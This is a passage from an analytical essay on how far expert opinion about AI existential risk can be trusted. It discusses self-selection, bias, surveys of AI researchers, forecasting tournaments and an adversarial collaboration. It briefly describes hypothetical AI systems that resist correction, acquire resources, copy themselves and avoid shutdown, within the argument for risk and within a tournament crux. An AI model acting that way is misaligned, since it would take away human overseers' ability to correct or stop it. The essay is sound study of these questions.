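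One difference between theists and AI risk specialists favours the specialists. Many theists believed in God long before they read any philosophy, so their arguments may have had little to do with their belief. Few people expect an AI catastrophe before they have met some version of the argument for it, and whether they stay in AI risk work probably depends largely on whether they find that argument convincing. A specialist's conviction is then some evidence for the argument, if good arguments convince people more often than bad ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on how many others read the same material and were not convinced, which is rarely recorded.

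In both fields, the people most worth listening to may be those who studied the subject at length and reached the minority view, for the same reason that advice is worth more when it goes against the adviser's known leaning.

### Testimony and argument

Facts about a speaker matter most when a listener has only the speaker's word. In one of Goldman's examples, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. If he then says that 91 is not prime because 7 × 13 = 91, the blindfold makes no difference, since you can do the multiplication yourself.

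Specialists offer both testimony and arguments. "I have worked on this for ten years and I think the chance is 20%" is testimony, and evidence of bias weakens it. The usual case for existential risk from AI is an argument, with roughly four steps:

- Developers will probably build systems that are better than people at most of the work that gives people control over the world.
- Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system has the aims its makers intended.
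- A system with other aims would tend to resist correction and acquire resources, because both are useful for almost any aim.
- It might succeed before anyone could stop it.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and a layperson can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if it lies outside the field and a layperson may be able to. A layperson can partly assess the first step by watching what AI systems do from year to year. The second depends on technical research that she would struggle to judge. The third uses no difficult words, so it looks easier to judge than it is. Goldman points out that a novice can understand a statement and still be unable to assess it. The fourth involves computer security, military affairs and politics, so most AI researchers are laypeople about parts of it too.

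Checking all this takes a long time, even for a professional researcher. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) says he set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought, but found the question much harder than he had expected. He spent several months reading, thinking and talking to people, which is longer than most voters or legislators can spare, before publishing what he called "a few observations".

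Some premises are themselves testimony. If a developer reports that its model deceived the people testing it, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test, an argument that uses this result depends on the company's word, so the company's interests matter even if the reasoning is valid.

Goldman suggests that people who can't judge the premises can assess experts less directly, by watching two of them argue. If one rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other can't answer the rebuttals, that is some sign that the first has more expertise. He warns against relying on quick and polished answers, which may only show that the speaker is a practised debater.

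Self-selection makes this test less reliable for AI risk. A specialist who has discussed the subject for ten years will have heard most objections many times. A sceptical computer scientist who works on something else may be hearing her replies for the first time, and could lose the debate even if he were right. A full-time theologian would have the same advantage over an atheist physicist. The test would be fairer if the sceptic had prepared for as long as the specialist.

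### Arguments that nobody has looked for

A layperson who checked every published argument correctly could still reach the wrong conclusion if those arguments were a lopsided sample. Sempere worried about this selection among arguments. Careful reading can't correct for it, because nobody has written down the missing arguments. Selection among people makes the problem worse if those who find the case unconvincing leave the discussion early, since they seldom write out their reasons.

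Rob Bensinger, who thinks disaster is very likely, considers this kind of appeal to selection almost trivial. He argues that every widespread claim has been selected partly for reasons unrelated to evidence. People presumably assert twelve-syllable sentences a little less often than eleven-syllable ones because they are more cumbersome, yet everyone still feels able to judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When both sides of a question have had advocates for decades, he says, a reader can usually find the main arguments with only a few more minutes of searching. He sees no need to default to uncertainty when the arguments look strong.

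The syllable example is weaker than it looks, because selection by length removes arguments for and against AI risk alike, whereas Sempere was worried about selection by conclusion. If each side of a question had 20 good arguments to find, but one side had done three times as much work and found 15 to the other's 5, a reader who collected all 20 published arguments would see a three-to-one majority on an evenly balanced question. More searching wouldn't help, but knowing about the unequal effort would, because the reader could then expect such a majority even if neither side had the better case.

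Bensinger has a better point about individual arguments. If an argument seems sound at every step, the mere possibility of an undiscovered objection is a poor reply, and it gets weaker the longer capable opponents look for a flaw without finding one. Arguments for AI risk now have opponents, whose objections Yampolskiy collected in a 2021 review, and investors and developers have strong reason to pay for a convincing rebuttal.

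Unknown objections are therefore a more serious problem for extreme estimates than for moderate ones. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% must be confident that almost no important objection has been overlooked, while an estimate of 10% leaves much more room for error. An estimate of one in a million has the same problem, since it requires being just as confident that nobody will discover a good new argument for the danger.

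### Sceptics have interests too

People who dismiss the risk are often no more disinterested than the specialists. Specialists can point this out when accused of bias, but it doesn't make them any more reliable.

The reply does rule out discounting only one side. Suppose a listener starts at a probability of 10%. Warnings from specialists multiply his odds by four, and reassurances from sceptics divide them by four, which brings him back to 10%. If he dismisses only the specialists as biased, he falls to 2.7%, whereas dismissing both groups leaves him at 10%.

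The symmetry therefore lowers trust in both sides, and leaves the listener with his starting opinion and whatever arguments he can check. That opinion has an origin too, perhaps in films or his own temperament, and he has no special reason to trust it. He could justifiably discount one side more than the other if he had evidence that its interests distorted its judgement more. The amount of money involved is weak evidence of that, because a modest salary may sway someone with no other career more than a large investment sways someone with many investments.

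Few people apply such discounts fairly to themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross tested for what they called the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. According to Ballantyne, such tests confirm that it is widespread. One cause is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Another is that they assume they see things as they are, so they conclude that a well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who agreed with it did. Some of the blind spot may come from how people interpret the survey questions, but even participants who had read other people's honest accounts of their thinking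 still saw more bias in those people than in themselves.

Ballantyne concludes that people are justified in dismissing their opponents as biased less often than they would like, and should therefore hold controversial views with less confidence. On AI risk, this applies to a specialist who thinks catastrophe nearly certain as much as to an investor who thinks it absurd. Neither can rule out their own bias by introspection. Ballantyne compares people who may be biased to a pilot who knows that thin air can impair her judgement without her noticing. Rechecking her fuel calculations won't reassure her, because she would be using the same possibly impaired brain, so she needs an oxygen detector. The nearest equivalents for beliefs about AI are checks that don't rely on anyone's opinion of their own fairness, such as comparing the answers of people with different things to gain, or scoring their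 forecasts against what happens.

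## Surveys of AI researchers and of AI risk specialists

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely between groups. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5%. The median guest at a summit on existential risk in early 2026 said 25%. A few weeks later, the audience at a public lecture on the subject gave an average of about 50% before it began. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference between these groups. It may also have distorted the survey's 5% figure, because most of the researchers who received the survey did not reply.

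### Whether worried researchers reply more often

The 5% comes from a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed everyone they could trace who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about catastrophe. In the first, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) would one day exist, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The second question was about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three versions,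 assigned at random, with medians of 5%, 5% and 10%.

About 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%, but 85% of those invited did not respond. Based on the response rate alone, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9%, if every non-respondent would have given a lower probability, to 94%, if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but a small response bias could still move the median. A profession split evenly at 5% would produce the observed result if about 17% of the more worried half and 13% of the less worried half replied. For the true share to be 30%, the response rates of the more and less worried groups would have to be about 29% and 9%, and a gap that wide would need some explanation.

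The organisers tried to keep opinions from affecting who replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says that the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so fear of extinction can't have prompted many people to reply. The organisers also sent several reminders and offered everyone $50, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate substantially. Recipients could still have connected the survey with risk, since the email carried the organisers' names and linked to earlier rounds. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations under various affiliations and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for predicting extinction. The choice made no systematic difference to the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

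Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely to reply. These gaps bias the result only if the underrepresented groups hold different opinions, and mostly they didn't seem to. Region was an exception. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or a similar outcome, compared with 5% for those with one from Europe or North America, so having too few of them should have made the overall estimate slightly too low, rather than too high as critics suggest.

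But this comparison can't show whether people's opinions of AI risk affected who replied, because nobody can look up the opinions of those who didn't. For example, one academic might reply because she is worried, while another of the same seniority and nationality ignores the email because he isn't.

The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had little interest in the subject. Respondents reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (roughly, they couldn't remember thinking about it) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times), the median estimate for extinction or similar was 5%, the same as for respondents as a whole. People who have hardly thought about AI extinction are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they fear it, so AI Impacts concludes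 that strongly motivated people did not produce the 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which also limits how many of them could have been specialists.

This is a good defense of the survey against the charge of self-selection, but it relies on respondents who had given the question almost no thought, and an outsider has little reason to defer to their first guesses.

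Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median, 9%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge, about a similar comparison, that people may think about a subject because it already concerns them. They also print figures that suggest a much wider gap, but these can't be right as they stand. The figures have 71% of the people who had thought more, but only 34% of those who had thought less, putting over 10% on an extremely bad outcome. Elsewhere the same paper gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which means at most half of each group could have answered above 10%.

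### Objections to the questions and the funders

Some researchers do decline to take part in surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk.

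If people who share Dietterich's view usually refuse to answer, the remaining answers will be too high. Only 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, which limits the bias from people who refused after seeing the questions. If all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share of respondents at 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median to just under 5%.

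The real effect is probably smaller. According to AI Impacts, people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who started, 95% finished. Researchers who recognised the organisers and deleted the email are harder to count. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of recipients used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention going to long-term risks instead of systemic problems.

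Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her with more work. She suspected that those who did respond would be junior people and people keen to be heard. Senior researchers did respond less often, but their answers were similar. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, 48%, among those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. Mitchell also objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. People who published only at those conferences were never invited, so a higher response rate would not have fixed this.

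Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and critics worry that the organisers wanted to please these funders. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to flatter a funder. Much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and it would be odd to spend some $100,000 reducing bias and then reintroduce it.

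The reply is persuasive about deliberate slanting, for which nobody has presented evidence. It doesn't address selection by the funder, which would show in the choice of questions, the subject of Dietterich's complaint. Tim van Erven, who did answer the survey, told Scientific American that he later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

The wording of a question also affected the estimates. The version of the extinction question that covered only a loss of control over AI got a median of 10%, while the version that covered extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general got 5%, even though the second includes the first. Grace and colleagues found a far larger inconsistency in the dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance at every occupation was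 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents said 5% when they meant one in a million. Someone who meant a tiny number would probably write 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain as rounding. Still, because the median depends so much on wording, it is better evidence that AI researchers take the possibility seriously than that they assign it a 5% probability.

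Other surveys of AI researchers support the same conclusion, though their estimates differ. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey, answered by 524 of 2,652 researchers, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In the 2024 survey that Alexander mentions, the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was at least 10%. Opinion may have shifted as AI improved, but different people replied each time, and some of the questions differed.

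### Probabilities and worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints to take an unpaid survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but their analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited.

One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written answers, which the team sorted by hand into 51 categories. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

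That figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling future AI or "aligning" it, which means making sure it has the aims people intend. Alignment and control was a separate category with 4.0% of the answers, and human disempowerment was another with 1.0%. Together with existential risk, they make up at most 8.4% of the answers, because one answer could count in up to three categories.

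O'Donovan and colleagues did not compare respondents with non-respondents, and they assume some self-selection. They study the social side of science and technology, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and for focusing on existential risk. They call their result a corrective to AI safety's attention to speculative risks. If survey organisers tend to find what they expect, the two surveys should err in opposite directions, so it is useful to check whether both results could be true.

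The probability that researchers assign to extinction from AI does not show how they rank it among their worries. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and the chance that AI will flood politics with convincing lies at 70%, their median for extinction is 5%, yet all 100 may name political lies as their greatest worry. Researchers may also worry more about a harm that has already begun, or one that they could do something about.

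The respondents to AI Impacts' survey put their worries in much the same order. When Grace and colleagues gave them a list of 11 possible problems, 86% said the spread of misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked below misinformation, authoritarian control and economic inequality.

A 5% chance that everyone dies is worse than most of the things people named to O'Donovan and colleagues, and someone who firmly believed in it would probably mention it first. Few did, which suggests that many of the 5% answers mean something like "I can't rule it out". Such answers contradict the claim that AI researchers find the idea absurd, but they don't show that most researchers are afraid.

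O'Donovan and colleagues also found that respondents' worries varied with their expectations of AI. About half thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey did not define, was inevitable. This half was more likely than the other respondents to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%).

### Surveys of specialists

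In February 2026, the guests at the Centre for Effective Altruism's invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety answered questions about their views. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question also covered other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, though the guests' comments were mainly about AI.

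Jan Kulveit, who works in the field, objected to how the organisers had presented the results. He said they had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, given them memos by some of its most prominent supporters, then polled them and described the answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for concern about it. But he thought the memos had influenced people less than Kulveit implied, since many guests would have thought about these questions beforehand, and he saw a wide range of views among them.

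The middle half of the 59 answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine were 70% or higher, so the respondents were not all repeating one number. But the lowest answer was 5%, which is the median among AI researchers at large. It is far more likely that people who study the subject closely and end up below 5% aren't invited to the summit, don't accept, or leave the field than that almost no such people exist. Even the researchers who told AI Impacts that they had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines had a median of only 9% on a similar question, so many of them must have been below 5%.

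The same survey gives weak evidence against a simple version of the claim that the guests exaggerated the danger to bring in money. If they had, one would expect them to ask for more money to deal with it. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average answer on whether to put more resources into AI takeover was −0.14. They preferred to spend on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78. Kulveit pointed out that the question was confusing, because some people may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. The memos had also recommended the highest-scoring option.

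### Whether knowledge produces the worry

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines whether concern about AI risk rises with knowledge of AI safety ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their familiarity with four AI safety concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

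Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned about AI risk. Among those at least fairly familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn an AI off if it misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

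Field's respondents were also more familiar with instrumental convergence than the figure of 21% in his abstract suggests. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept fairly well or better, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

Only about ten people in the sample, or 9%, were safety researchers. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one seventh, so perhaps only seven answered those questions. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the study and to which Field belonged. They strongly disagreed that people can always turn AIs off, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. A group this small, drawn mostly from one programme, can't represent a profession, particularly when the question is whether its members learned their opinions from each other.

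Field's reading test was a better way to separate learning from selection, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. Each participant read one of four short texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose piece describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects.

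If learning the arguments made people worry quickly, the three warnings should have had more effect than the article. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect a modest difference. They also read for only a few minutes, whereas specialists spend years on the subject. The test counts against the idea that one good essay persuades most experts, but it can't show that longer study has no effect.

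A live event seems to have had more influence, though on a very unusual group of people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an evening at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a short talk and then responded to counterarguments from Kestin and questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

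Before the talk, the Harvard audience's average probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. On the question that Kestin and Soares had adapted, the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since the Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded. A question with identical wording, on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, allows a cleaner comparison. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The two groups differed in age and were surveyed at different times, but the gap shows how much a provocative title can affect who attends a talk.

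In that audience, people who had heard little about AI risk were about as worried beforehand as people who had heard a lot. Among the experts Field surveyed, those who knew more were more concerned. Selection could explain the difference. People who know nothing about a subject and aren't worried about it seldom attend an evening event on it, so the newcomers in the audience were probably more worried than newcomers in general. A researcher who surveyed only such audiences could wrongly conclude that knowledge and worry are unrelated.

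By the end of the event the average had risen to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These results suggest that worry about AI is not purely a matter of temperament, because some newcomers changed their minds after hearing the case. But the study had no comparison group, the speaker is one of its co-authors, and people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, so the results leave out anyone who left because the talk hadn't convinced them.

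### Industry and academia

If employers' interests affected researchers' opinions, researchers at companies should be less worried about AI than those at universities. Three of the surveys allow this comparison.

| Survey | Measure | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 12.75% |
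| O'Donovan and colleagues | Name hype as their main worry | 4% | 7% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Name harm to the environment as their main worry | 2% | 0% |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Average agreement (1–5) that catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Average agreement (1–5) that safety work often wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 |

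There is almost no sign that working in industry affects researchers' views on extinction. The two sectors' medians in AI Impacts' survey are equal, and Karanam reports that about the same share in each sector named existential risk as their main worry. Industry researchers do seem slightly more optimistic in general. They gave more probability to good outcomes, and in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey they were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. But they were also more likely to complain of hype, which is surprising given that their employers profit from it. The differences in Field's survey go in both directions and could easily be due to chance, since it included fewer than 20 people from industry.

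So many people answer 5% or 10% that one group could be noticeably more worried than another and still have the same median. In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents to one version of the extinction question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% for another version, and that small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%. Equal medians could hide a difference of similar size between industry and academia.

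Industry researchers were also much less likely to reply to AI Impacts, and those who did may not be typical. Selection into jobs can make a company's staff either less or more worried than the profession as a whole. "Industry" includes anyone who does AI research for a firm, such as an engineer at a bank. None of these surveys separates out the staff of AI developers, whose employers have by far the most to lose if governments decide the danger is real.

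In the question most clearly connected to company profits, O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should be allowed to train their models on text and images without the creators' permission. A rule requiring explicit permission would be very expensive for developers, yet 43% of the industry researchers favoured one, compared with 47% of the academics, and the team found no significant difference between the sectors.

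## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

Survey respondents usually answer a question about extinction in a minute or two and face no penalty for a careless answer. Participants in a forecasting tournament have months to think and earn rewards for forecasting well. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

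### Experts and superforecasters

Participants made their own forecasts and revised them in teams over four stages, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade each other. The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would soon have an answer, but it could not reward a correct forecast of extinction by 2100 because no one would be alive to receive the prize. For the long-range questions, it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

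The Forecasting Research Institute released the results in July 2023 with a post, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the AI and nuclear rows below, "experts" means experts in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
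| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

According to the post, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio of the experts' extinction estimate to the superforecasters' was about the same for nuclear war as for AI. This fits better with a tendency for specialists in any danger to rate it highly than with something peculiar to the AI field, such as its donors or friendships. Similarly, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks.

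The way the institute found its experts weakens this comparison. It contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people volunteered, and the institute picked the 80 with the most expertise: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. About 42% of the experts had been to an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 42% figure covers experts in all of these fields, so contact with EA could have raised the nuclear estimates as well as the AI ones.

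The nuclear experts don't seem to have taken their number from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book and the best-known source in EA, which counts against that explanation. *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at about 0.1%, and the experts' median for extinction alone was more than five times that. Still, this is the median of about a dozen people who volunteered for a tournament on existential risk, and other nuclear experts may be less worried.

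A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argued that the median risk estimate among all AI experts was probably lower than the median among the tournament's experts, because people who are already concerned are more likely to take part. The same contributor disputed that good forecasters think the risk is low, since members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, had given much higher estimates. Another commentator made the same point about Samotsvety but conceded that a few examples are weak evidence, partly because of the social ties involved.

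The two groups disagreed less about priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risks, both gave AI the largest share, perhaps because they thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants discussed the questions for months and could earn money by persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated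 how worried other participants were about AI in the long run.

Specialists can make extreme long-range forecasts without being biased. A specialist who thinks that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people at most kinds of work, and expects that to take decades, should forecast fairly ordinary events for the next two years and a high risk later. A sceptic who forecasts a very low risk by 2100 is equally unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

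Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain away. It suggests that the strongest believers spend their time among people who agree with them, or that they find their arguments more convincing than others do. Either would support the criticism that the specialists are too alike, but would not show that they are wrong about AI.

The announcement also reports that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because most people take their own opinion as a guide to what others think. Most estimates in the tournament were low, so this habit would have helped anyone with a low estimate to predict the others' forecasts, whatever their skill as a forecaster.

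The format may have been part of the problem. One participant recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had good experiences changing his mind in conversation, but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, spent discussing a dozen other questions as well, was too little time to absorb them.

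### A debate between people chosen for disagreeing

The institute tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about a subject study it together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting, online discussion and video calls, all about AI. Rosenberg and Karger published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

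There were 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the wider EA community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Eleven people recruited this way do not represent the field. Because the institute chose both groups for their opinions, the gap between them reflects its choices and can't be used to estimate how divided experts are in general. The study could, however, test whether people this far apart would come closer if they worked hard to understand each other.

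| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

"Existential catastrophe" had a narrower meaning here than in most of the surveys. It meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. A future in which humanity survived in large numbers but under permanent machine control would not have counted.

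The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20% partly because of events outside the study. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, six members of the group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The researchers then considered four explanations for the remaining disagreement.

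The study gave moderate evidence that the participants engaged properly. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and everyone spent at least 25 hours on the project. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said he saw no sign that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Nobody tried that, though, and the specialists on the concerned side had spent years on the subject.

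**They expected different things to happen soon.** To examine this, participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. In the institute's example of a fairly good crux, a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't.

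One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This was partly because the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of happening. Karger said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, and that without it their estimate would fall to about 0.09%. People who expect to change their estimate only slightly on average may therefore still change it a great deal after a surprising result.

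These answers bear on whether the specialists would have been worried whatever the evidence. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress went by without such abilities appearing. The sceptics, who were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments, said they would worry more after a real demonstration. By 2030 it should be possible to see whether both groups respond as they said they would.

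**The two groups had different long-term expectations.** There was good evidence for this, but the long-term forecasts also showed more agreement than the estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The sceptics' median chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years was 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. But the concerned group thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. People in denial about the danger would be unlikely to give it a 30% chance, even over a thousand years. One sceptic objected to the label because he considered himself concerned about the risk too.

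There was also evidence that the two groups saw the world differently in general. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of large mammals, many of which died out when a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. These habits of thought could come from temperament, training or experience, and the study can't show which habits lead to more accurate beliefs.

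The sceptics also put in more hours, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which made the researchers wonder if they were more conscientious. The concerned participants may instead have needed the background reading less or had busier jobs, and a sample of 22 people is too small to tell.

This failure to converge also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such studies on various subjects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

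### Waiting for one's peers

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. This looks damaging, because people who follow the evidence should care about what is discovered, not what their peers conclude from it. Rosenberg and colleagues offer two interpretations.

On one reading, people defer to those whose approval or judgement matters to them, so a concerned participant would become less worried if her colleagues did, even if they had no good reason. On the other, the colleagues' change of mind is a sign that something important has happened. Nobody in 2023 could list every discovery that might make AI look safer by 2030. A question about whether well-informed people have become less worried covers all of them, so it should be more informative than a question about any one of them. Rosenberg and colleagues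 think the second reading is more likely, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

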